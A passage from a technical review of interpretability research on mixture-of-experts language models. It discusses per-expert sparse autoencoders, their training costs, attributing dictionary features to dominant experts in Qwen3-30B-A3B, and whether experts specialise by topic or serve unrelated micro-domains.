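Sorting the expert outputs into banks may also slow training. A batch contains 131,072 expert outputs, an average of 1,024 per bank, but the number varies by bank. The code reserves a fixed amount of space with a 10% margin and stops with an error if any output does not fit. Unused space wastes time.

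Bistras and Johnson did not complete a profile, a measurement of how long each part of a step takes, so they don't know which suspected cause matters most. A profile would measure how much of the wide banks' training time goes to scoring. If scoring took half of it, cutting scoring by a factor of 16 would reduce the total to 0.53 of the original. Since the measured total was 1.10, the per-expert design would have added other work equal to 57% of the wide banks' run. If scoring took only a tenth of the time, the added work would be 19%, and even a perfect implementation could save no more than about 9%.

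In ordinary SAEs, scoring features seems to take a large share of training time only when dictionaries are wide. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M took only 2.9 times as long to train when it was made four times as wide. The times for three widths fit a straight line, and about a third of the narrowest dictionary's training time does not depend on width. Routing might therefore start to speed up training only when dictionaries have far more than 65,536 features. No published work appears to have sped up training by reusing a model's own routing.

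Mudide and colleagues did not measure a speed-up either. They compared operation counts and expected large training runs to be faster with each small SAE on its own processor. Per-expert banks suit this arrangement because each bank picks its own four features, so the processors do not have to compare scores with one another. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary did require that comparison.

### Reaching the same quality with fewer tokens

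Total training time also depends on how many tokens a dictionary needs. After five million tokens, the per-expert SAEs explained 0.508 of the variance, more than the 0.481 that the wide rank banks reached after ten million. Even at 1.12 times the training time per token, they would have passed the wide banks' final score in about 56% of the time. The per-expert transcoders scored 0.358 after two million tokens, above the wide banks' final 0.347.

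This advantage depends heavily on the baseline. The narrow transcoders finished at 0.371, which the per-expert ones had not reached after two million tokens. Bistras and Johnson give no timings for the narrow transcoders, which score as few features per token as the per-expert ones and have only 4,096 features to store and update.

On average, routing should not leave features with too few training examples. A per-expert bank trains on one sixteenth of the tokens, but it also has one sixteenth as many features as a wide rank bank. If every slot is in use, a feature in either design is active about 4,900 times during the run. Banks for rarely chosen experts would probably need a longer run.

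### Costs outside the dictionary

Training also requires activations from the model. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 3.8 billion active parameters, so running the first 15 of its 30 layers takes very roughly 1.9 billion multiplications per token, about ten times as many as scoring all 65,536 features. For a dictionary of this size, using fewer tokens would therefore save more computation than scoring fewer features, unless researchers train many dictionaries on the same stored activations.

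Per-expert SAEs need eight activation vectors of 2,816 numbers per token, while a layer-output SAE needs one. At 16 bits per number, the per-expert activations for ten million tokens take up about 450 GB, compared with 56 GB for the layer output. A researcher could instead store only the layer's input and rerun the chosen experts during training. If each expert has the usual three matrices, rerunning them takes about 48 million multiplications per token, four times as many as scoring the open banks. The two steps together take 59 million, which is still about a third of the number needed to score a single wide dictionary.

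The per-expert design has no bank for the shared expert, and adding one could cancel the remaining savings in computation. The shared expert runs on every token, so routing cannot reduce the computation its dictionary needs. It also seems too important to leave out. In a preliminary analysis of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which components influenced the model's predictions and found that, in most layers, the routed experts accounted for about half of the influence at most. Giving the shared expert its own dictionary of 65,536 features would add 185 million multiplications per token, bringing the layer's total to 196 million. That is slightly more than one dictionary of the same width on the whole layer's output would need.

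## Which experts produce each dictionary feature?

Zhuo and colleagues used their split of a feature's activation to find which experts produce the features at layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 8 of 128 experts run on each token. In each layer, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert. At layer 30, many experts had features with a common theme, such as Java or geometry. The calculation traces where an activation comes from, but Zhuo and colleagues did not remove any experts, so they did not test whether the model needs a particular expert to produce it.

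Most earlier studies counted how often the router picks each expert on text already sorted into domains such as code or mathematics. Zhuo and colleagues object that these domains are broad and that the researcher chooses them in advance. For example, a mathematics problem may contain a long story, and every token of the story counts as mathematics. Counting also gives equal weight to an expert that barely contributed and one that supplied most of the output.

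### Three very large dictionaries

Each of the three layers has its own TopK SAE, trained on the layer's output, with 2²⁰ features, or 512 times the dimension of the residual stream. Training started with 1,000 active features per token, reduced this to 100 over the first 10,000 steps, and used about 3.2 billion tokens. The text came from the training corpus of Olmo 3, another language model. Five eighths was pretraining text, a quarter was written-out reasoning, and an eighth was instruction-following examples.

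The fraction of variance unexplained was 12.6% at layer 4, 25.1% at layer 30 and 7.6% at layer 46. All the expert labels come from layer 30, which has the worst reconstruction of the three. The features there leave a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the labels don't identify which experts produced that part.

All later statistics come from a separate set of 1.5 billion tokens. Every feature was active at least once on this set, and about 143,000 times on average.

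### Why the activation splits exactly

ReLU and TopK do not change the value of a feature that stays active, so the activation of an active feature i is w_i · y + b_i, where w_i is its encoder row. Replacing y with the weighted sum of the expert outputs gives

f_i = Σ_j g_j · (w_i · u_j) + b_i, with j running over the chosen experts

For example, suppose three experts run, with gating weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their outputs have dot products of 4, −1 and 2 with the encoder row, and the constant is −0.4.

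| Expert | Gating weight | Dot product with encoder row | Contribution | Share of positive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

The contributions sum to 2.1, and adding the constant, −0.4, gives an activation of 1.7. To get the shares, Zhuo and colleagues set negative contributions to zero and divide the positive ones by their total, which is 2.4 here.

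They drop negative contributions because the data on them would be biased. The analysis covers only active features, so it would miss the strongest cases of suppression, where an expert pushes a feature down enough to switch it off. Dropping negative contributions also makes an expert that mainly suppresses features appear to do nothing. On average, between 1.3 and 2.1 of the eight chosen experts contributed negatively to an active feature, depending on the layer.

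The split also depends on the encoder row, not the feature's direction. Suppose the encoder row is (1, −1) and the direction is (1, 0). An expert that writes (1, 0) contributes 1 before weighting, while an expert that writes (1, 1) contributes 0, even though both write equally far along the direction. Contributions therefore measure which experts activate the feature, and these may differ from the experts that write along its direction.

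### From shares on one token to dominant experts

To describe a feature in general, Zhuo and colleagues average each expert's share over the whole set of tokens, counting it as zero when the feature is inactive or the expert does not run. They then divide by the total over all experts. This division cancels the tokens on which the feature is inactive, so the result, the contribution fraction, is simply

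s(j, i) = the average share of expert j over the tokens on which feature i is active

Expert j is a dominant expert of feature i if s(j, i) is at least 0.2, so a feature can have at most five. The score depends on both how often an expert runs and how much it contributes. An expert that supplies 90% of the activation on only a fifth of the feature's tokens scores 0.18 and doesn't qualify, while one that supplies 25% on all of them does. The score weights these tokens equally, however strongly the feature activates on them.

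### Are contributions more concentrated than gating weights?

Zhuo and colleagues first checked whether large contributions merely reflect large gating weights. For each token, they sorted the eight gating weights from largest to smallest, and for each active feature on that token they sorted the eight shares in the same way. They then averaged by rank. Both lists sum to one. At layer 30, the averages were:

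| Rank | Gating weight | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 |

They conclude that the concentration is not a by-product of routing. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because any uneven set of numbers looks steep once sorted. If a feature's activation were split among eight experts at random, with every split equally likely, the largest share would average 0.34 even though no expert was favoured.

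A fair baseline would replace the encoder rows with random directions and repeat the calculation on the tokens where those directions score highest. Zhuo and colleagues did not run one, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the dot products with a random direction are independent between experts and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Given that the weighted sum is large, the expected share of expert j in it is

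g_j² / Σ_l g_l²

The weights are squared because an unusually large sum comes mostly from the experts whose terms vary most. With the average weights at layer 30, the top-weighted expert would supply about 37% of a meaningless feature's activation. The table omits the average weights for ranks 4 to 7, but any values consistent with the others give nearly the same answer. Sorting by contribution raises the 37% slightly, and dropping negative terms lowers it slightly, so 0.512 should be compared with something near 0.4 rather than with 0.231.

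The estimate also ignores differences in length between expert outputs. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* found that Mixtral's two chosen experts usually produce the longest output vectors. This tendency was weaker in a DeepSeek model and absent in Grok. If longer outputs go with larger weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the baseline is even higher.

Even if each feature did come mainly from one or two experts, a token could still need more, because its features can draw on different experts. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of the model with only the top-ranked experts running. Its average score on eleven tests was 67.5 with all eight experts, 66.8 with six, 62.1 with four and 22.7 with two.

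### Most features have one or two dominant experts

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Exactly one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Exactly two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Three or more | about 3% | about 1% | about 4% |

This result is stronger evidence of specialisation than the sorted shares. Each contribution fraction is for one specific expert, so an expert can reach 0.2 only by contributing to the same feature on many tokens. If the leading expert changed at random from token to token, every fraction would be close to 1/128, or 0.008.

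An expert could still exceed the threshold because of routing alone. Zhuo and colleagues justify 0.2 by comparing it with 0.008, but only eight experts run on any token, and the top-ranked one has an average weight of 0.231. If the router ranked the same expert first on all the Java tokens where a feature is active, that expert would probably count as dominant even if its output were no more closely related to the feature than the other seven outputs.

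Shuffling the eight dot products among the experts that ran on each token would test this, because it keeps the routing but removes any special link between an expert's output and the feature. If most features still had one dominant expert, dominance would mainly reflect the router's ranking. Zhuo and colleagues do not include this control. The closest existing experiment, Bistras and Johnson's random-identity control on Gemma 4, does not test whether features have dominant experts.

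Another study suggests that routing explains part of the pattern. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did not train a dictionary. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the layer output on text from different domains, such as medicine and code, in six models including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Experts with an unusually large share of a domain's neurons also tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the models. Adjusting for how often each expert ran reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38, so how often experts run does not explain the whole association.

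Rare features are a smaller concern. A feature that is active on only one token will almost always have a dominant expert, because the largest expert's share on a single token averages about half. The average feature has far too many activations for this to matter, but Zhuo and colleagues do not show how activation counts are distributed across features.

### Features that split or absorb one another

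The number of features with one dominant expert may also depend on dictionary size, because a broad feature can split into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Suppose a code feature gets all its activation from expert 50 on Java text and from expert 57 on web pages, and the two kinds of text are equally common. This feature has two dominant experts. If a larger dictionary splits it into a Java feature and a web feature, each has one dominant expert, although the model is the same.

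Features can also absorb one another, so that a broad feature stops activating on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, the Java feature might not activate on import statements because another feature covers them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Zhuo and colleagues, whose dictionaries are very wide, acknowledge both problems. Training a second dictionary with, say, 65,536 features on the same layer would show how much the percentages depend on width.

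An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, the design Zhuo and colleagues used, recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Most of the missed features were rare.

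### How much do experts' features overlap?

Every expert at every layer was dominant on some features. At layer 30, the minimum was 224 features per expert and the median was 7,395. Zhuo and colleagues measured the overlap between two experts' sets of features by dividing the number of shared features by the number in at least one of the sets. The median overlap over all 8,128 pairs was between 0.00010 and 0.00014 in the three layers. Between 37.5% and 40.5% of pairs shared no features, and on average 46% to 59% of an expert's features had no other dominant expert.

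The low overlap between experts follows mostly from the earlier result that few features have two or more dominant experts. At layer 30, the counts imply that a pair of experts shares about 35 features on average, no matter which experts dominate the same features, which gives an overlap near 0.002. Zhuo and colleagues measured an average of 0.0016.

The overlap between experts is uneven. A typical pair shared only one or two features, while a tenth of the pairs accounted for 78.5% of all sharing at layer 30. The largest overlap there was 0.098. Of the 20 pairs that overlapped most, 19 were of experts in the same broad domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. Experts 57 and 69, for instance, both handle JavaScript. Shared features contribute to both experts' labels, which could help put them in the same domain, but they made up a median of only 12.3% of these experts' feature sets.

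### Labelling the experts of layer 30

Zhuo and colleagues randomly sampled up to 2,000 of each expert's features and asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, to explain what each one is about. They gave the model the five passages on which the feature was most active, five passages drawn at random from its other activations, and the ten word pieces that the feature's direction most promotes and most suppresses. The model could also answer that a feature was uninterpretable. The researchers then made a word cloud from each expert's explanations.

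The feature explanations were more informative than the routed tokens. Expert 72's most prominent routed tokens were function words such as "the" and "of". Even after Zhuo and colleagues removed the five most common tokens and reweighted the rest, the expert's connection with algorithms was barely visible. One of its features activates only on the "<=" sign in a binary search. GPT-5.5 labelled it as a binary search loop condition, whereas a token count would have recorded only the sign.

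For each of four experts, Zhuo and colleagues named a theme and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each feature explanation belonged to it. For comparison, they used 2,000 features drawn from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features on the theme | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
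| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The contrast is far too large to be due to sampling chance. However, these four experts are illustrations, and Zhuo and colleagues do not report such shares for the rest, so the typical expert may be less specialised. Some experts have labels that combine unrelated themes, such as algorithms and fitness for expert 72. The theme names also came from looking at the same experts' features, so the test confirms a pattern the researchers had already seen.

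Readable labels are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random directions, random activation patterns, or directions that stayed close to their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, these SAEs received scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

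The Java result does not depend on label scores in this way, because it compares one expert with others using the same labelling procedure. But a partly random dictionary might show the same contrast. If the router sends most Java text to expert 50, any feature active mainly on Java text will tend to draw on that expert. Repeating the analysis on a dictionary with random directions would separate what the SAE learned from the effect of routing.

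*The Expert Strikes Back* labels whole experts without starting from an SAE, and *RouterInterp* (2026) uses features to explain the router's choices instead of the experts' outputs.

### Eleven domains

GPT-5.5 also labeled each of the 128 experts in at most nine words, based on the expert's word cloud, and then grouped the labels.

| Domain | Experts | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming |
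| Text form | 21 | punctuation and text formatting |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | coordinate and Euclidean geometry |
| Applied science | 18 | food chemistry and nutrition |
| Language | 8 | idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | animals and classical arts |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | programming identifier and variable names |
| Safety and advice | 5 | refusal constructions and safety request framing |
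| Commerce | 5 | monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Society and law | 5 | legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | date, time, and duration expressions |

Computing and mathematics together account for 37.5% of the experts. Three of the domains (text form, language, and entities and identifiers) are not subjects, but they contain 36 experts. A study that sorted text by subject in advance could not have found these domains.

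The number and size of the domains depend partly on the instructions. Zhuo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for 6 to 13 groups, ideally about 10, and told it to prefer one large group to several small ones. They also told it to place an expert with a mixed label by its main theme, preferably one shared with other experts. The computing group therefore includes expert 111, whose label is "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and expert 70, whose label mentions recipes.

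Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the split reflects the model's training data. Llama 3's published mix was roughly 25% mathematical and reasoning tokens and 17% code, but Qwen has not disclosed its mix, so their explanation remains a conjecture. The SAE's training text is another possible cause. A quarter of it was reasoning, which could have led the SAE to devote more features to mathematics and code, and the experts' labels come from those features. Training another SAE on text with a different mix would help separate the two possible causes.

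### Would removing an expert remove its features?

Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing or editing an expert would mainly affect the features on which it is dominant. In the worked example, removing expert A and rescaling the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives −0.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the feature switches off. But if a researcher prevents the router from choosing an expert, the router picks the next-ranked one, which may write something similar. The change also affects other features, and because only 100 can be active, a feature may drop out because others became stronger.

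Kissane and colleagues took this extra step with attention heads, after using the same kind of split. The features of head 10.2 in GPT-2 small suggested that it had two unrelated jobs, copying digits and completing web addresses. They built test texts for each job and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets of texts, which confirmed the roles without relying on the SAE.

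An expert in an MoE model can be sharply specialised without being necessary. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which handles images as well as text and has the same number of layers and experts as Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified 727 experts that image tokens visit often and text tokens almost never. These experts received 24.8% of the routing choices for image tokens, and their output vectors were of ordinary length. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over eight perception tests and a test of reading text in images, no more than removing random sets of the same size did. Removing 424 experts that image and text tokens both use heavily lowered accuracy by 31.5 points on eight image tests.

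This result is compatible with the account of expert 50, because Ge and colleagues selected experts by how often the router picked them, not by their contribution to features, and measured the model's accuracy, not its features. But it shows that other experts can often make up for the loss of a specialised one, so a contribution fraction of 0.8 does not mean that the feature would disappear without that expert.

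Some experts also matter for reasons a topic label would miss. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) removed three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, and the model began to repeat itself and lost its ability to reason. The same experts stood out whether the text was Chinese, mathematics or code. Zhuo and colleagues did not study any of these three layers.

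Researchers could test the hypothesis without training a new dictionary, because Zhuo and colleagues released theirs. They could block expert 50 on Java text and measure how far the activations of its features fall, compared with those of other features on the same tokens. As a control, they could block another expert that runs equally often on that text.

Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model, and others would need their own dictionaries, but the split works for any layer whose output is a weighted sum of its experts. In a model with a shared expert, such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the split for an SAE on the full layer output would include an extra term for the shared expert on every token. If that term is usually large, the shared expert could be dominant on many features, and fewer features would have a routed expert as their only dominant one.

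## Does an expert serve one topic or many unrelated features?

The answer seems to depend on whether researchers look at what makes the router choose an expert or at what the expert outputs. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, the features that best predict when the router chooses a given expert cover many unrelated subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the outputs of some experts relate mostly to one recognisable theme. No study appears to have made both measurements on the same layer, so differences between the models or the methods could explain part of the disagreement.

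### Two hypotheses

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue in *RouterInterp* that some experts must serve several fine-grained categories of text, because there are far more categories than experts in a layer. They call these categories micro-domains, and their examples from medical text are anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. The question is which micro-domains share an expert.

The domain specialisation hypothesis holds that an expert serves related micro-domains, so a single topic such as medicine explains when the router picks it. The superposed specialisation hypothesis holds that an expert serves unrelated micro-domains, so explaining its routing requires a list of them. One reported expert responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

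Experts specialise under both hypotheses, which differ on whether one expert's specialities are related. The specialities could also share an operation instead of a topic, such as completing words split into several tokens. Lasy and colleagues think this is a promising way to understand routing but did not test it. *The Expert Strikes Back* reaches a similar view without using an SAE and calls experts "fine-grained task experts".

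### The argument from interference

Features in superposition interfere little if they are rarely active together. Lasy and colleagues argue that this favors routing unrelated micro-domains to the same expert, which can then reuse its neurons for each. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 0.01% of tokens. If they are related, so that one is active on a fifth of the other's tokens, both are active on 0.2%, or 20 times as often.

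However, two features interfere only if they are active on the same token, and features from one topic often are not. A Java import statement and a Java loop share a topic but occupy different tokens, so one expert could serve both. Related micro-domains may also need some of the same processing. If the router sent them to different experts, each expert would have to learn that processing separately, and the interference argument leaves out this duplication.

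Mixing unrelated features also weakens the router's response to each one, because the router scores each expert with a single row of weights. To raise an expert's score for 20 unrelated features, the row must point partly along 20 directions. If those directions are perpendicular and equally important, a row of length 1 has a component of 1/√20, or about 0.22, along each. One unit of any of these features then raises the score by 0.22, compared with 1 for a row devoted to that feature, while unrelated variation in h disturbs both scores about equally. A longer row would not help, because it would amplify the disturbance too. Related features that share a direction would weaken the response less.

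Toy models show that routing can follow what experts represent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports on small models with 100 features and 10 experts. When an expert represented more features monosemantically, the router generally used it less often on arbitrary inputs and more often when those features were active. The exception was an expert with four such features under one of the two initialization schemes. Because features in a toy model have no subject matter, the experiment cannot show whether related features end up in the same expert.

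### The argument from load balancing

Lasy and colleagues point out that a single text usually stays on one subject, so a small training batch covers few subjects. To keep the load-balancing loss low on such a batch, the router has to spread tokens from the same subject over many experts.

The formula for the loss shows when this matters. Take a layer with 64 experts, one expert per token, and a router that confidently sends half of all code tokens to one expert and half to another. On a batch made up entirely of code, the loss is

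64 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5) = 32

compared with 1 for an even spread. On a batch with 32 equally common subjects, each with two experts of its own, every expert receives 1/64 of the tokens and the loss is 1. The loss therefore does not penalise subject specialists if each batch is a good mixture.

OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, which Lasy and colleagues describe as about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of its training data. The number of texts in a batch matters more here than its share of the training data. Even if every text were 4,000 tokens long, a batch would contain a thousand of them, enough to cover the broad subjects in roughly their usual proportions. The argument would be stronger if the training code balanced each processor's smaller share of the batch separately. The batch size for gpt-oss is not public.

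Even if the load-balancing loss spreads each subject across the layer's experts, individual experts could still specialize in matters of form, such as punctuation or word endings. Load balancing is therefore a reason to expect few subject specialists, but it doesn't suggest that an expert's features are unrelated.

### Predicting the router's choices from features

Lasy and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream just before each layer's attention block. For gpt-oss-20b, they used Arditi's public SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. For OLMoE, they trained their own TopK SAEs, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token, on 100 million tokens at layers 3, 7, 11 and 15. The router reads the residual stream after attention, so these features lack any information that attention adds in the same layer.

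They then trained one logistic regression per expert to predict, from the SAE features active on a token, whether the router picks that expert. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the strongest coordinates of the residual stream, either in its ordinary basis or along its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), using as many coordinates per token as the SAE has active features. The simplest baselines used only how often each token, or pair of adjacent tokens, goes to each expert.

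| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Strongest coordinates | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Strongest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over experts. Both models run one expert in eight, so a classifier that always answered "chosen" would score about 0.22. The SAE features did best in both models, and their advantage over token statistics was much larger in gpt-oss-20b.

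The result varies between layers. With 128 active features per token, the SAE scores in gpt-oss-20b were 0.569, 0.702, 0.730, 0.439 and 0.789 from layer 4 to layer 20. At layer 16, the strongest ordinary coordinates scored 0.559, higher than the SAE's 0.439. The SAE also reconstructs worst at this layer, leaving 19% of the variance unexplained. Lasy and colleagues suspect that poor reconstruction limits the prediction.

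They also kept only the few strongest features on each token. At layer 20, the score was 0.280 with one feature, 0.617 with eight and 0.789 with all 128, so routing depends on many features at once. They take this as a sign that experts respond to several distinct concepts, but it is compatible with both hypotheses. An expert devoted to medicine would probably also need many features, because no single feature is active on all medical text.

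### Choosing the features that represent an expert

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed a short list of features for each expert. They started from the routing margin, which for expert j is

m_j = s_j − τ_j

where s_j is the expert's router score and τ_j is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router picks expert j when m_j is positive. With scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 and k = 2, for example, the third expert has a margin of −0.1.

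The contribution of feature i to the margin is approximately

c_ji = f_i · (d_i · ∇m_j)

Here f_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and ∇m_j is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation vector. The estimate ignores the SAE's reconstruction error and the possibility that removing a feature changes which expert sets the threshold. The feature's score for the expert is its average positive contribution on tokens where the router picks the expert, minus the same average on all other tokens.

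Finally, they assign each feature to at most one expert, the one for which it scores highest, and keep each expert's top features. Classifiers restricted to these features predicted routing better than classifiers restricted to features chosen by either of two simpler rules. One rule compared raw activations, and the other compared each feature's direction with the expert's row in the router.

Under this procedure, a feature that several experts respond to appears on only one expert's list, so the other experts' lists show features that rank lower for them. The score also averages over all of an expert's tokens, including those where the feature is inactive. A very common feature, such as one for punctuation in technical text, can therefore outrank a rare one that depends much more strongly on the expert.

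### Eleven clusters out of a possible 20

Lasy and colleagues took the top 20 features for each expert and had a language model explain each one from its strongest examples. They converted the explanations into vectors and used k-means to group them into about 50 clusters. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

On average, the features occupied 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. The domain hypothesis, as they state it, predicts 1. Placing 20 features at random among 50 equal clusters would give

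50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

They conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence but cover many disjoint micro-domains. The results are closer to chance than to a single cluster, but both of these reference points are questionable.

The prediction of 1 cluster for a single-topic expert is too strict, because related micro-domains need not share a cluster. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases might well be separate, and a medical expert's features would then occupy at least two. If the clustering covered only the selected features, gpt-oss-20b would supply 640 of them (32 experts × 20 features), or about 13 per cluster on average. An expert's 20 features could not all fit into a cluster of that size.

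The chance level of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, but k-means usually produces unequal ones. If five large clusters held half the features and the other 45 held the rest, random placement would give about 13.4. Shuffling the features among experts while keeping the real clusters would give a proper baseline.

Experts could also average 11 clusters and still each have a main theme. Suppose some of an expert's 20 features fall in one cluster and the rest land at random in 50 equal clusters. If about eight features (roughly 40%) belong to the main theme, the expert occupies 11.3 clusters. On the same assumptions, two experts that Zhuo and colleagues present as specialists would also occupy several clusters. Expert 50 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 86.7% of the sampled features concern Java, would occupy about 3.6, and expert 76, where 59.1% concern arithmetic and polynomials, would occupy about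 8.5.

### Explaining an expert with a list

Lasy and colleagues then tested whether a person could use the features to understand an expert. For each of an expert's top 45 features, they collected passages where the feature is active and the router picks the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router does not pick it. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one description of the expert from these passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then used the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens the router sent to the expert.

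| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tokens, without a language model | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages where the expert writes most strongly | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.417 | not given |
| Passages grouped by SAE feature | 0.492 | 0.602 |

These are again F1 scores, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The token baseline on gpt-oss-20b is therefore barely informative, and the improvement of about 65% over it is less impressive than it sounds. The conference abstract of *RouterInterp* gives this gain as 77%. The improvement over the best description written without SAE features is 18%. The judging seems reasonably reliable, since on 150 passages two people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the language model 86% of the time.

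The descriptions written from whole passages were too broad. They caught 81% of the passages that went to the expert, but only 30% of the passages they flagged actually went to it. The feature-based descriptions caught 64%, and 47% of their flags were correct. This fits the superposed hypothesis, because a single summary of unrelated uses has to be vague. It is a weak test of that hypothesis, though, because grouping passages by feature would probably also improve the description of an expert with one broad topic.

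Expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which Lasy and colleagues picked at random as an illustration, has a description with four parts:

- injuries and medical conditions, with tokens such as "bruis" and "haemat"
- code, mathematics and other structured writing
- the last pieces of brand names and technical terms
- electronic components such as diodes and rectifiers

These topics are unrelated, but several of the examples are pieces of longer words, including "bruis" in "bruises", "rect" in "rectifiers" and "Le" in the brand name "Leitz". Part of the list could therefore reflect one task, completing unusual words, which would look like unrelated subjects if the features were sorted by topic.

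### Does routing follow subject or meaning?

Lasy and colleagues also checked for subject specialists without using features. They ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert, they divided each part's share of the expert's tokens by that part's share of the whole corpus. If code supplied 10% of the corpus and 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 3.

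Most ratios were near or below 1. Some experts had strong peaks on code or scientific papers, but no separate group of experts was devoted to one part of the data. This is good evidence against experts that each serve one broad subject, at least in this model. It does not rule out a Java specialist, which would also receive tokens from other text, or an expert devoted to a grammatical function found in every part.

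Wang, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization* by studying groups of experts. They examined three models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. A small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, received most of the routing weight regardless of subject, even in models that already had shared experts.

Frequently chosen experts need not account for most features. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues found that the ten experts dominant on the most features held 20.1% of all links between features and their dominant experts, compared with 7.8% if the links were spread evenly. Routing weight favors experts that run on common tokens, whereas a count of features treats a rare Java feature and a common punctuation feature alike. A committee of experts could therefore handle most ordinary tokens while other experts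 cover most rare concepts.

There is also evidence that routing depends on a token's meaning and not just its identity. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, compared which experts run on a word when two sentences use it in the same sense or in different senses. They also replaced a word in a fixed sentence with a similar or dissimilar one. In models with more than 100 billion parameters, the overlap between the chosen experts differed significantly between these conditions.

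An earlier version of their study, on DeepSeek-R1, also used an SAE and found that tokens sharing a feature tended to activate similar experts. Both hypotheses predict this, because under each the router sends a given micro-domain to particular experts. The hypotheses differ on which other micro-domains go to the same experts, and neither the overlap experiments nor the shared-feature result tests that.

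### Specialisation during training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses SAE features to measure how far experts specialise by meaning. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing with model quality, although one might expect it to if specialisation explains why MoE models work well. The paper interprets these results as a sign that there may be an optimal degree of specialisation.

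This counts against the view that more specialised experts always make a better model. The idea that there is an optimal level of specialisation is more speculative, since many other things change during training. Testing it would require raising or lowering specialisation while holding the rest of the training fixed.

*Output Dilution* (2026) found less change during training for one kind of information, moral content. The study used 11 of OLMoE's published checkpoints, from 20 billion tokens of training to about 5 trillion, and trained a probe (a small classifier) for each expert to detect moral content. At the earliest checkpoint, the probes already averaged 92.1% accuracy in the best layer, and 1,006 of the 1,024 experts in the model scored above 75%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts score the same, stayed between 0.012 and 0.018 in the best layer throughout, and no group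 of moral experts formed at any point.

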